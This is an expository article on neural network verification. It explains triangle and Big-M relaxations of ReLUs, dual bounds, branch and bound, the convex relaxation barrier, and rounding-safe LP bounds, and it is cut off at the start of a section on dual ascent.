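# Solving tight convex relaxations for neural network verification: primal and dual algorithms

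## The bounding problem and the relaxations used to solve it

Neural network verification is the problem of proving that a trained neural network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing can find an input that violates the property but cannot prove that none exists. A common property is local robustness, which means that a classifier gives the same label to every input that differs from a given input by at most ε in each coordinate (for an image, each pixel). Other properties are specific to the task. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. One property to verify was that the score for the advice "clear of conflict" always stays below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

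Interest in robustness grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that they still resemble the original but change the network's answer. Attack algorithms look for such inputs by heuristic search, so a failed attack proves little. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, note that new classes of attacks often defeated defences that had seemed successful when published. Verification tools are meant to give a guarantee that also covers attacks not yet invented. The seventh VNN-COMP, a competition for these tools, took place in Lisbon in 2026. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers compare scalability and speed by running every tool themselves on standard hardware, with networks and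 properties in standard file formats.

Many of these tools handle networks built from ReLUs, neurons that apply the function max(0, v). Many also rely on computing a lower bound on the worst value a network output can take. They get the bound by solving a convex relaxation, an easier optimisation problem whose feasible set contains everything the network can produce. Tighter relaxations let the tools prove more properties but take more computation to solve. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) call computing these bounds the main bottleneck of branch and bound, the usual method for deciding with certainty whether a property holds.

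### A single output to minimise

A ReLU network alternates affine layers, which multiply a vector by a weight matrix and add a bias, with ReLUs, which apply max(0, ·) to each entry. The input is x, the pre-activations of layer k (the values entering the ReLUs) are vₖ, and the post-activations (the values leaving them) are yₖ. A classifier ends in an affine layer with one output per class and predicts the class with the largest output.

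To prove robustness against one rival class, a verifier has to show that the correct class's output minus the rival's stays positive. That difference is an affine function of the last hidden layer, so the verifier can fold it into the final layer and obtain a network with a single output p. The same device covers any Boolean combination of linear inequalities on the outputs, as Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed. If one of several inequalities must hold, the new output is a maximum; if all must hold, it is a minimum; and additional ReLU layers can compute either. In this canonical form the property is true exactly when p is positive for every input in the set C. The verification problem is then to minimise p subject to these constraints:

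- x ∈ C
- v₁ = W₁x + b₁, and vₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁yₖ + bₖ₊₁ for each later layer
- yₖ = max(0, vₖ) for each hidden layer k = 1, …, n−1
- p = vₙ

Whether the property holds depends only on the sign of the minimum. If L is a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum, every input in C gives an output of at least L, so a positive L proves the property, however far below the true minimum it lies. A negative L does not settle whether the property holds, because the true minimum may still be positive or negative. Running the network on any input in C gives an upper bound on the minimum, and if that value is zero or negative, the input is a counterexample.

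A very small network shows the difficulty. It has two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, one hidden neuron y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output p = 0.25 + x₂ − y. (A strictly layered network could carry x₂ forward through a second ReLU, since x₂ is never negative.) The property to verify is that p is positive. When x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, the neuron is off and p = 0.25 + x₂. When x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, the neuron is on and p = 1.25 − x₁. Both expressions have a minimum of 0.25, so this is the true minimum of p and the property holds.

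### Why verifiers settle for a bound

The hand calculation worked because one neuron has only two phases, off and on. Once every neuron's phase is fixed, the network is affine and the minimisation is easy, but m neurons have up to 2ᵐ combinations of phases. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. A clause of three literals q₁, q₂, q₃, each 0 or 1, becomes the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which equals 1 if at least one literal is 1 and 0 otherwise. Finding a suitable network input therefore means finding an assignment that satisfies the formula.

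In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in both halves of that proof. The original argument for membership in NP was to guess an input and check it, without showing that a suitable input has a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the phases of the ReLUs, which leaves an ordinary linear program to solve. The difficulty therefore lies in choosing the phases, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded. They also proved that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

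Later results limit what exact algorithms can achieve even when the input has few dimensions or the weights are randomly perturbed. A network with ℓ layers, n neurons in each hidden layer and d inputs has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions, and an algorithm can enumerate them. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that this enumeration is essentially optimal, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how slowly any algorithm must solve logical satisfiability. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, added random noise to every weight and bias and showed that, under a standard complexity assumption, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every network perturbed this way, even if the networks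 have only one hidden layer. These are worst-case theorems. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard, and verifiers do decide many practical cases. But the theorems give good reason to look for a lower bound first and to attempt the exact minimum only where that bound is not enough.

A relaxation gives a lower bound L by replacing the feasible set of the verification problem with a larger, convex set that contains it. The minimum over the larger set can only be lower or equal, so it is a valid L. When C is a box, as it is for local robustness, the ReLU equations are the only nonlinear part of the problem, so a relaxation only has to replace those.

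### Intermediate bounds

To relax a ReLU tightly, a verifier first needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on its pre-activation v over all inputs in C. These are called intermediate bounds. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and y = v. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and y = 0. Both kinds of neuron are stable and need no relaxation, because a linear equation describes them exactly. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable and does need one. Tjeng and colleagues say they could verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs exactly partly because a large share of the neurons were stable.

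Interval arithmetic finds l and u with the least computation. For an upper limit, it sets each incoming value to its own upper limit if its weight is positive and to its lower limit if its weight is negative. In the small example, this gives v = x₁ + x₂ − 1 the range from −1 to 1, which is exact because the inputs vary independently. In deeper layers it loses information, because neurons that share inputs do not vary independently. De Palma and colleagues give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1, two first-layer neurons y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) and y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 1), and a second-layer pre-activation y₂ − 2y₁. Interval arithmetic combines the largest y₂, which is 3, with the smallest y₁, which is 0, and gives an upper limit of 3. These values cannot occur together, because y₁ must be 1 when y₂ is 3. A linear program over the relaxed first layer lowers the limit to 2.25, while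 the true maximum is 2.

Better intermediate bounds take a lot of computation because each one is a separate bounding problem. A verifier has to minimise and maximise the pre-activation of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, because each layer's relaxation depends on the bounds for the layers before it. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that a practical network may require millions of these subproblems. A typical verifier therefore uses a fast propagation method for the hidden neurons and a slower relaxation only for the final output. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, describe this split as standard. Tjeng and colleagues instead tighten the bounds progressively, starting with interval arithmetic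 and solving linear programs only for neurons whose phase is still undetermined.

An ablation by Tjeng and colleagues shows how much these bounds matter. Every run used the same property and the same robustly trained classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their full method took 3.5 seconds per image on average. Solving linear programs for all neurons from the start raised this to 7.8 seconds. Computing the bounds over all valid images, rather than only those near the image in question, raised it to 58 seconds, excluding an hour of one-off preparation. The mean number of search nodes also rose, from about 2 to about 650.

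### The triangle relaxation

Consider one unstable neuron with pre-activation v between l and u and post-activation y = max(0, v). Plotted in the plane, its possible values form two line segments, from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and from there to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both segments is the triangle with those three corners. Its sides are three linear inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ v
- y ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

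The last inequality bounds the output above by the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), whose slope is u/(u − l). Because max(0, v) is convex, its graph lies on or below the chord, so the inequality never excludes a value that the neuron can take. Every point of the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, which the neuron attains, so no smaller convex set contains all the neuron's possible values. The triangle has area −lu/2, which shrinks as the intermediate bounds tighten and vanishes when either bound reaches zero, where the neuron becomes stable.

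Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced these inequalities for verification, and many later papers call the result the Planet relaxation. Replacing each unstable ReLU by its triangle turns the verification problem into a linear program, with a number of constraints proportional to the number of neurons. Ehlers also minimised and maximised each neuron's value under the program's constraints. This gives new limits l and u, which define smaller triangles, and the process can be repeated.

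In the small example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper side is y ≤ (v + 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂)/2. The output p = 0.25 + x₂ − y decreases as y increases, so it is smallest when y equals this upper bound, which gives p = 0.25 + (x₂ − x₁)/2. The minimum is −0.25, at x = (1, 0) and y = 1/2. Because this bound is negative, the relaxation fails to prove the property, even though the property is true. The bound is still tighter than the one from interval arithmetic, which combines the smallest x₂ with the largest y and gives 0.25 + 0 − 1 = −0.75.

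The network cannot produce the point responsible. At x = (1, 0) the real neuron has v = 0 and y = 0, and the real output is 0.25. The triangle admits y = 1/2 there because it considers only the sum v, not the inputs that produced it. Averaging the network's behaviour at (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives v = 0 and y = 1/2, but the averaged input is (1/2, 1/2). The input (1, 0) is a corner of the box, so it is not an average of any other points in it. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, use a nearly identical neuron, with 1.5 in place of 1, to motivate the single-neuron hull. This tighter relaxation includes the neuron's inputs and may need exponentially many constraints. Semidefinite relaxations, which constrain products of neuron values, are another way to improve on the triangle.

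### The Big-M form

A second description of the ReLU comes from mixed-integer programming, where some variables may take only whole values. It gives each unstable neuron a binary variable z that records the phase, 0 for off and 1 for on, and imposes four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ v
- y ≤ uz
- y ≤ v − l(1 − z)

If z = 0, the third inequality forces y to 0, and y ≥ v then requires v ≤ 0. If z = 1, the fourth gives y ≤ v, so y = v, and y ≥ 0 requires v ≥ 0. The encoding is therefore exact. The name Big-M refers to the constants that make a constraint inactive, which must be large enough not to exclude valid points. Here the constants are u and −l, and tight intermediate bounds keep them small. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) lists ten papers that apply this formulation to ReLU networks. It describes Big-M formulations in general as simple and compact, but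 with relaxations that are often poor.

To obtain a linear program, let z take any value between 0 and 1. The result looks different from the triangle, with an additional variable for each unstable neuron, but it allows exactly the same pairs (v, y). To see this, fix v and y and ask whether some z satisfies the last two inequalities. The first of them requires z ≥ y/u. The second, after division by −l (a positive number), requires z ≤ 1 − (y − v)/(−l). Given y ≥ 0 and y ≥ v, the lower limit is at least 0 and the upper limit at most 1, so a suitable z exists exactly when

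y/u ≤ 1 − (y − v)/(−l).

Multiplying both sides by −lu and collecting the terms in y gives y(u − l) ≤ u(v − l), which is the upper side of the triangle. Eliminating a variable in this way is called "projecting it out". For a given v, setting z = (v − l)/(u − l) allows the largest range of y. In the small example, at x = (1, 0), this gives z = 1/2, which means the relaxed neuron is half on, and both upper limits on y equal 1/2.

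The two forms have the same minimum, so solving either one to optimality gives the same bound. They differ in how many variables and constraints a solver handles and in how easily it can extend them, which affects speed and memory. The projection also shows that the gap in the small example appears only because two inputs feed one neuron. For a neuron with a single input, the triangle is already the tightest convex relaxation, as *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* notes.

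### Primal points, dual points and what each one proves

A linear program minimizes a linear function under linear constraints. Polynomial-time algorithms exist, but Ehlers notes that the older simplex method is often faster in practice, despite its exponential worst case. A point is feasible if it satisfies all the constraints. Here, a feasible point of the original, or primal, program assigns a value to every input and neuron such that each (v, y) pair lies in its triangle.

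Each such program has a dual, built from prices. Take a constraint written as g ≤ 0, remove it, and add λg to the objective, where the price λ, called a multiplier or dual variable, is zero or positive. The new objective is the Lagrangian. Let d(λ) be its minimum over the constraints that remain. At any feasible point of the original program g ≤ 0, so the added term is zero or negative and the Lagrangian is no greater than the original objective. Dropping the constraint also enlarges the set of permitted points, which can only lower the minimum further. Putting this together with the definition of a relaxation gives a chain that holds for every λ ≥ 0:

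d(λ) ≤ minimum of the relaxation ≤ minimum of the network's output.

The first inequality is weak duality. For a linear program with a finite minimum, strong duality also holds, meaning that the best choice of multipliers makes this inequality an equality. Salman and colleagues proved strong duality for a wider class of layer-by-layer relaxations, under a mild smoothness condition on the functions that bound each activation.

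In the small example, put a price λ on the upper side of the triangle and keep only the ranges 0 ≤ x₁, x₂, y ≤ 1. (The side y ≥ v plays no part at the minimum, so its price can be zero.) The Lagrangian is

0.25 + x₂ − y + λ(y − (x₁ + x₂)/2).

Each variable now has its own coefficient and its own range, so minimising means setting each variable to one end of its range according to a sign. The result is

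d(λ) = 0.25 − λ/2 + min(0, 1 − λ/2) + min(0, λ − 1).

At λ = 0 this equals −0.75, the bound from interval arithmetic. It is −0.5 at λ = 0.5, −0.25 at λ = 1, and −0.5 again at λ = 1.5. The best value equals the minimum of the triangle relaxation, by strong duality. The other values are weaker but still valid lower bounds on the network's output.

Primal points offer no such guarantee. The value of p at a feasible primal point is at least the relaxation's minimum, so it is an upper bound on that minimum, while a proof needs a lower bound. For example, the point x = (0, 1) with y = 0 is feasible and has p = 1.25, although the network's output goes down to 0.25. Mistaking such a value for a lower bound can make a false property appear proven. If the constant in the output were −0.1 instead of 0.25, the network would output −0.1 at (1, 0) and the property would be false, yet p would be 0.9 at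 x = (0, 1) with y = 0. A primal method has to reach the relaxation's optimum, or convert its result into a dual point, before it proves anything. Anderson and colleagues similarly say that rigorous dual bounds can guarantee robustness in a way that purely primal methods cannot.

Because of this asymmetry, an iterative dual solver can stop after any number of steps and report d at its current multipliers as an anytime bound. A verifier can end the run as soon as that bound turns positive. The bound is valid only if the inner minimisation is solved exactly or at least bounded from below. Much of the design of a dual solver therefore lies in choosing which constraints to dualise, so that the remaining problem splits into pieces with closed-form solutions, as it did for the three variables above. Primal points are still useful for finding counterexamples. The input part of a relaxation's minimiser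 is a natural candidate, and running the network on it gives an upper bound on the true minimum. In the example, the network returns 0.25 on (1, 0), so the true minimum lies between −0.25 and 0.25.

### From a bound to a decision

A verifier that stops at this stage is incomplete because it proves some true properties but leaves others undecided, including the one in the example. A complete verifier decides every property, given enough time. Tjeng and colleagues point out that the difference is less clear under a time limit, when a complete verifier also resolves only a fraction of its queries, though users can raise that fraction by waiting longer.

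Most complete verifiers work by some form of branch and bound. Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier methods that seemed unrelated, Reluplex and Ehlers's Planet among them, are instances of it. The procedure keeps a list of subproblems, at first only the full problem, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the list, often the one with the lowest lower bound, and split it. One way is to cut the input region in two. Another is to choose an unstable neuron and fix it as off in one branch and as on in the other.
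2. Compute a lower bound for each new subproblem from a relaxation, and an upper bound by running the network on an input from it.
3. If an upper bound is zero or negative, stop: the input is a counterexample.
4. Discard each subproblem whose lower bound is positive, since it cannot contain a counterexample, and return the others to the list.

The property is proved once the list is empty. Fixing a neuron's phase replaces its triangle with a linear equation and adds the constraint v ≤ 0 or v ≥ 0, so bounds never get worse from parent to child when the solver finds each relaxation's minimum. When no unstable neuron remains, the linear program is exact, so the procedure must end. In the small example, one split is enough. The output p is 0.25 + x₂ with the neuron off and 1.25 − x₁ with it on. The bound is 0.25 in both cases, so both branches close. The proof takes three bounding problems, including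 the original one, which could not prove the property alone.

Larger networks can require very many splits. Katz and colleagues verified the "clear of conflict" property on 41 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks they tried, with about 1.5 million case splits and 110 hours of computation in total, and ran out of time on the other four. Each of those networks has only 300 ReLUs. A tighter relaxation reduces the number of subproblems by closing branches earlier, and a faster solver reduces the time spent on each one. However, tighter relaxations are often slower to solve. The early systems solved every relaxation with a general-purpose linear programming solver, and Bunel and colleagues identify its running time as a bottleneck that can grow sharply with network size.

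## Solving the triangle relaxation exactly with a standard LP solver

With enough computers, a general-purpose solver can find the exact minimum of the triangle relaxation for fairly large networks. Salman and colleagues did this to measure how much a verifier gains by solving the relaxation exactly instead of approximating its minimum quickly. They used a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes and more than 22 CPU-years, and the gain was modest on most networks. They also proved that the lower bounds from a large family of verification methods cannot exceed the relaxation's exact minimum, whatever algorithm the methods use.

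### LP-ALL, LP-LAST and LP-GREEDY

The most exact method in the study, LP-ALL, has two steps:

1. Working forwards through the hidden layers, compute every neuron's intermediate bounds with two linear programs over the triangle relaxation of the earlier layers.
2. For each rival class, minimise the correct class's output minus the rival's over the relaxation of the whole network.

A network with m hidden neurons and K classes therefore needs 2m + K − 1 linear programs per image. MLP-B, a network in the study with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, needs 409 programs for one MNIST digit. The programs for one layer are independent, so a cluster can solve them in parallel.

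LP-GREEDY, which Wong and Kolter published in 2018, bounds the network's output without an LP solver. It replaces the two lower sides of each triangle with a single bound y ≥ αv, where α is between 0 and 1, so each neuron has one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound. Starting from the output, the algorithm replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its lower bound, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its upper bound. Repeating this layer by layer leaves a linear function of the input, whose minimum over a box has a closed form. This is a kind of bound propagation, and it amounts to setting the dual variables by a fixed rule instead of optimising them.

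LP-LAST is a compromise. It takes its intermediate bounds from LP-GREEDY and solves only the K − 1 programs of step 2.

In the small example with p = 0.25 + x₂ − y, the neuron's coefficient is −1, so LP-GREEDY uses the upper side of the triangle and gets −0.25, the exact minimum of the relaxation. When a coefficient is positive, its bound can be looser than the exact minimum, because it replaces the triangle's two lower sides with a single line. Any looseness in an early layer's bounds also loosens the triangles in every later layer.

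### The convex relaxation barrier

LP-ALL belongs to a family of layer-wise relaxations, which replace each activation function separately with convex constraints based on its input bounds. For ReLUs, the triangle is the tightest relaxation in this family. Two theorems by Salman and colleagues show that working with the dual does not give tighter bounds than the triangle.

The best dual bound equals the relaxation's minimum (strong duality), even for activations such as the sigmoid, whose relaxations have curved sides and so are not linear programs. The usual proof for convex problems requires Slater's condition, that some feasible point satisfies the nonlinear inequalities strictly, and verification problems can easily violate it. Suppose a neuron has zero weights and a bias of −1, but loose intermediate bounds of −1 and 1. Its pre-activation is always −1, where the upper and lower sides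 of the triangle meet, so no point lies strictly between them. Fixing the phase of a later neuron during branch and bound can have the same effect. The proof of this result avoids Slater's condition by showing that a small shift in the constraints lowers the minimum by at most a constant times the size of the shift.

The other theorem concerns dualising the original problem, with its exact ReLU equations, instead of the relaxation. This also gives valid lower bounds, because weak duality holds for nonconvex problems too. The theorem shows that the best of these bounds equals the minimum of the triangle relaxation, so none of them is tighter than the relaxation.

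A single neuron shows why. Suppose we attach a multiplier μ to the equation that defines its pre-activation v, and a multiplier λ to the equation y = max(0, v). The neuron then contributes a separate problem, which is to minimise μv − λ·max(0, v) for v between l and u. This expression is linear along each of the two segments of the ReLU's graph, so its minimum lies at (l, 0), (0, 0) or (u, u), which are also the corners of the triangle. For any choice of multipliers, minimising μv − λy over the whole triangle therefore gives the same value as minimising it over the ReLU's graph. In the small example, the best multipliers are λ = 1 and μ = 1/2. They give a bound of −0.25, below the true minimum of 0.25, even though the calculation uses the exact ReLU rather than the triangle.

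Salman and colleagues call this common limit the convex relaxation barrier. Solving the relaxation, solving its dual and dualising the original problem all stop at the same value, and quicker methods such as LP-GREEDY can at best reach it. They list three reasons why the value falls short of the network's true minimum:

- The relaxation treats the inputs of a layer's ReLUs as if they ranged over a box, which discards correlations between neurons in the same layer.
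- Loose intermediate bounds in early layers make later ones looser, so the error accumulates with depth.
- Every unstable neuron adds some slack of its own.

Methods that address any of these can pass the barrier. Branch and bound does so by splitting unstable neurons, and *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) by tightening the constraints on each neuron. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) interprets the theory more favourably, as an explanation of why bound propagation works well on box-shaped input sets, where its treatment of each neuron is close to the best possible.

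### How tight the exact solution is

The theorems do not determine how far the barrier is from the exact result on trained networks. Salman and colleagues measured this first through robust error, the share of test images that have a misclassified input within ε. An attack gives a lower bound on robust error, because each adversarial example it finds confirms an error. A verifier gives an upper bound, because the images it certifies cannot count as errors. Their attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. For a near-exact reference, they ran the mixed-integer (MILP) verifier of Tjeng and colleagues with a time limit of 3,600 seconds.

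Some of the networks were trained normally, some on PGD adversarial examples, and some to minimise a loss based on Wong and Kolter's dual bound, which makes them easier to verify. The results below are for MLP-B on the MNIST test set. For the last two kinds of training, a separate network was trained for each ε.

| Training | ε | Error without attack | PGD lower limit | MILP range | LP-ALL upper limit | LP-GREEDY upper limit |
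|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For verification | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| For verification | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, solving the relaxation exactly with LP-ALL lowers the upper bound on robust error from 71.34% to 61.59%. The MILP verifier lowers the bound to 34.37%, even though it runs out of time on some images. So for at least 27% of the test images, the network is robust but the triangle relaxation cannot prove it. A better LP solver could not verify those images, because LP-ALL already finds the relaxation's exact minimum.

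On the networks trained for verification, by contrast, the MILP verifier always finished, and LP-ALL comes close to its exact answer. At ε = 0.3, LP-ALL closes nearly all of the gap between LP-GREEDY and the exact answer, but the network misclassifies 39% of images without any attack, so the tight bound has little practical use. At ε = 0.1, where the network is accurate, LP-ALL improves on LP-GREEDY by only about one point.

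These figures come from small networks with one or two hidden layers. Salman and colleagues ran a second experiment on larger networks, including convolutional ones, to measure the certified radius, the largest ε for which a method can prove robustness around a given image. They found this radius by repeatedly raising or lowering ε, and used PGD in the same way to find an upper bound on the true radius. Because LP-ALL took so long, they tested only ten images from each dataset.

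On MNIST, the PGD radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained for verification. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2. For a small convolutional MNIST network with ordinary training, the mean certified radius was 0.0150 with LP-GREEDY, 0.0163 with LP-LAST and 0.0189 with LP-ALL, compared with 0.0527 for PGD. Part of this gap may come from PGD, since a stronger attack might succeed at a smaller radius. The MILP results in the first experiment do not have this ambiguity, so they are better evidence that the relaxation itself is loose.

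In an adversarially trained network with nine hidden layers of 500 neurons, most of the improvement from exact solving came from the intermediate bounds, which also require nearly all the linear programs. LP-LAST raised the mean radius by only 6% over LP-GREEDY, from 0.0208 to 0.0220, while LP-ALL raised it by 37%, to 0.0285. In shallower networks the two methods often gave the same radius. Differences of a few per cent mean little, because the search stopped at a tolerance of 5% of the greedy radius.

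Salman and colleagues note that the barrier matters less when the aim is to train a network that a verifier can certify, because training can adapt the network to a loose bound. They cite Gowal and colleagues, who trained networks using plain interval arithmetic and reached state-of-the-art certified accuracy at the time, although interval bounds are usually very loose. The barrier is a more serious obstacle to verifying a network that was trained without regard to verification.

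### Why standard solvers are slow on this problem

Salman and colleagues solved their programs with ECOS, the fastest open-source solver they found for the task. They estimate an average of about 10 seconds per program. At one program per neuron, ten images on a network with 10,000 neurons require roughly 100,000 programs, which take a million seconds, or about 11 days, on one machine. Computing each neuron's minimum and maximum separately doubles the count. The whole study involved around 100 million jobs, so even a short scheduling delay per job would have added up.

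The time per program rose with the width and depth of the network. It also rose with each layer, because a neuron's program includes all the layers before it. Robustly trained networks took longer than ordinary ones, whereas the MILP verifier was faster on robustly trained networks. Salman and colleagues suggest that the LPs took longer because their implementation did not simplify the program when a neuron was stable, and robust training tends to produce many stable neurons.

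General-purpose solvers mostly use the simplex method or an interior-point method. The simplex method moves from corner to corner along the edges of the feasible set, and each move depends on the previous one. An interior-point method moves through the inside of the set and needs fewer steps, but each step solves a large system of linear equations, usually by factorising a matrix built from the constraints. Factorisation is fast when most entries are zero, but a fully connected layer between two groups of 500 neurons contributes 250,000 nonzero entries, and the nine-layer network above has eight such blocks. Factorising a dense n × n matrix takes on the order of n³ operations, while multiplying such a matrix by a vector, as the network does when it runs, takes on the order of n².

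Convolutional layers have a different structure, which standard solvers make little use of. The first layer of the study's small convolutional network has 256 weights (16 filters of 4 × 4), which it reuses across the image. Writing this layer as linear program constraints for an MNIST image produces a matrix with more than 40,000 nonzero entries. Deep learning software applies the filters directly, without building this matrix. De Palma and colleagues describe the ability to exploit this structure and GPU parallelism as an advantage of specialised dual solvers over off-the-shelf ones.

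GPUs suit first-order LP solvers, which need only matrix–vector products, better than standard solvers, which also factorise matrices. In *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, Lu and Yang (2025) compared GPU and CPU speeds on matrices from 383 benchmark problems. For matrix–vector products, the GPU's advantage grew with problem size. For the two kinds of factorisation they tested, it followed no consistent trend with size, and for one of them the GPU had little or no advantage on average. The first-order solver *cuPDLP.jl* (2023) roughly matched the simplex methods of the commercial solver Gurobi at high accuracy, though Gurobi's interior-point method still did better. In *H-PDLP*, Lu and Tang (2026) designed a GPU solver that can also certify that a program has no feasible point.

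However, these solvers speed up one large program, while computing intermediate bounds means solving thousands of smaller ones. *GEAR* (2026), a GPU solver for general nonlinear problems, makes this distinction and instead runs many small bounding problems in parallel by bound propagation. Solving fewer programs also saves time. The standard method in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) solves linear programs for every unstable ReLU. Using interval bounds instead for 50% to 90% of these neurons made verification 2 to 9 times faster on a power-grid benchmark, with the same number of properties proved.

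Exact solving is still useful when a verifier reserves it for a few important bounds. *Fit-LRP* (2026) optimises only the final bound exactly, on a CPU, for nonlinear functions in cyber-physical systems. This reduced the number of subproblems enough to beat GPU-based branch and bound on some of the hardest instances. The paper notes the usual limitation that the linear programs, unlike the intermediate bounds, do not run in parallel on a GPU.

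### Turning a solver's answer into a proof

Even an "exact" LP solution from a standard solver is approximate, because the solver uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of digits, and accepts small violations of the constraints. Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming*, gave an example with small integer coefficients on which many leading mixed-integer solvers failed. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that a neural network verifier that ignores rounding errors can certify robustness where adversarial examples exist.

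Solving the program in exact rational arithmetic removes the problem but is far too slow for most uses. Neumaier and Shcherbina's alternative is to keep the fast solver and repair its dual solution afterwards. Collect all the variables of the relaxation in a vector w and write the program as minimising cᵀw subject to Aw ≥ b, with each variable wⱼ between finite limits lⱼ and uⱼ. Let λ ≥ 0 be the approximate multipliers from the solver, with any slightly negative entries set to zero. Define the residual r = c − Aᵀλ. Then for every feasible w,

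cᵀw = λᵀAw + rᵀw ≥ λᵀb + Σⱼ min(rⱼlⱼ, rⱼuⱼ).

The inequality holds because Aw ≥ b and λ ≥ 0, and because rⱼwⱼ is smallest at one end of the range of wⱼ. The right-hand side is therefore a valid lower bound for any λ ≥ 0, whether or not the solver converged. Rounding errors can still make the computed value too high, so the verifier must either round every operation in the direction that lowers the result or use interval arithmetic.

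The small example shows what can go wrong without this repair. The optimal multiplier on the upper side of the triangle is 1. Suppose the solver stops at 0.999, which leaves a residual of −0.001 on y. Treating that residual as zero gives −0.2495, which is above the relaxation's true minimum of −0.25 and so is not a valid lower bound. The formula accounts for the residual and gives −0.2505, which is valid. A good solver's error would be much smaller than 0.001, but even a much smaller error can make a failed proof appear to succeed when the minimum is close to zero.

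The method suits network verification because every variable has finite limits: the input lies in a box and the intermediate bounds limit the neurons. Hoen and Gleixner (2024) explain in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* that an infinite limit can make the safe bound minus infinity, and that tight limits keep the loss small. The intermediate bounds must themselves be safe, so LP-ALL needs the repair after every linear program, not only the last. The repair takes little time compared with solving the program. Keil, in *Verified Linear Programming*, gives the work as on the order of n² operations when all limits are finite.

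Implementing the repair needs care because two of the formulas that Neumaier and Shcherbina published contain sign errors. *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*, by Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues, identified the errors, which dozens of citing works had not reported. On a test problem whose minimum is −18,000, the faulty formula gave a lower bound of about −3,023, which is invalid because it is above the minimum. The corrected formula gave about −18,963.

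To find out how often rounding changes a solver's decisions in practice, Hoen and Gleixner rechecked those made by SCIP, an open-source mixed-integer solver, on 57 easy problems and 50 chosen for numerical difficulty. In the great majority of cases every decision was correct, and where errors occurred they usually affected fewer than ten leaves of the search tree. These were general optimisation problems rather than network verification problems, and a proof of safety has to hold in the rare cases too.

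A dual vector also lets another program check the bound without trusting the solver. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) defines a dual vector with rational entries as a certificate. If a subproblem has no feasible point, a Farkas vector can certify this. Its entries are multipliers that combine the constraints into an evident contradiction. The method in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) stores a Farkas vector at each leaf of the search tree so that a simple checker can replay the proof.

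A safe LP bound applies to the network evaluated in exact arithmetic. But the deployed network rounds, and its output can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, a problem that *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines. The GPU verifier in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) covers every possible order for bound propagation by replacing each coefficient with an interval, which doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations.

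## Dual ascent on the triangle relaxation

A dual solver can avoid the matrix factorisations that slow standard LP solvers on deep networks. Each update to the multipliers only involves multiplying vectors by the weight matrices and their transposes, as in a network's forward and backward passes. Deep learning software can therefore run the updates for many bounding problems in one batch on a GPU. In their paper on Lagrangian decomposition, De Palma and colleagues computed up to 45,000 bounds at once.

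### Bound propagation as one dual point

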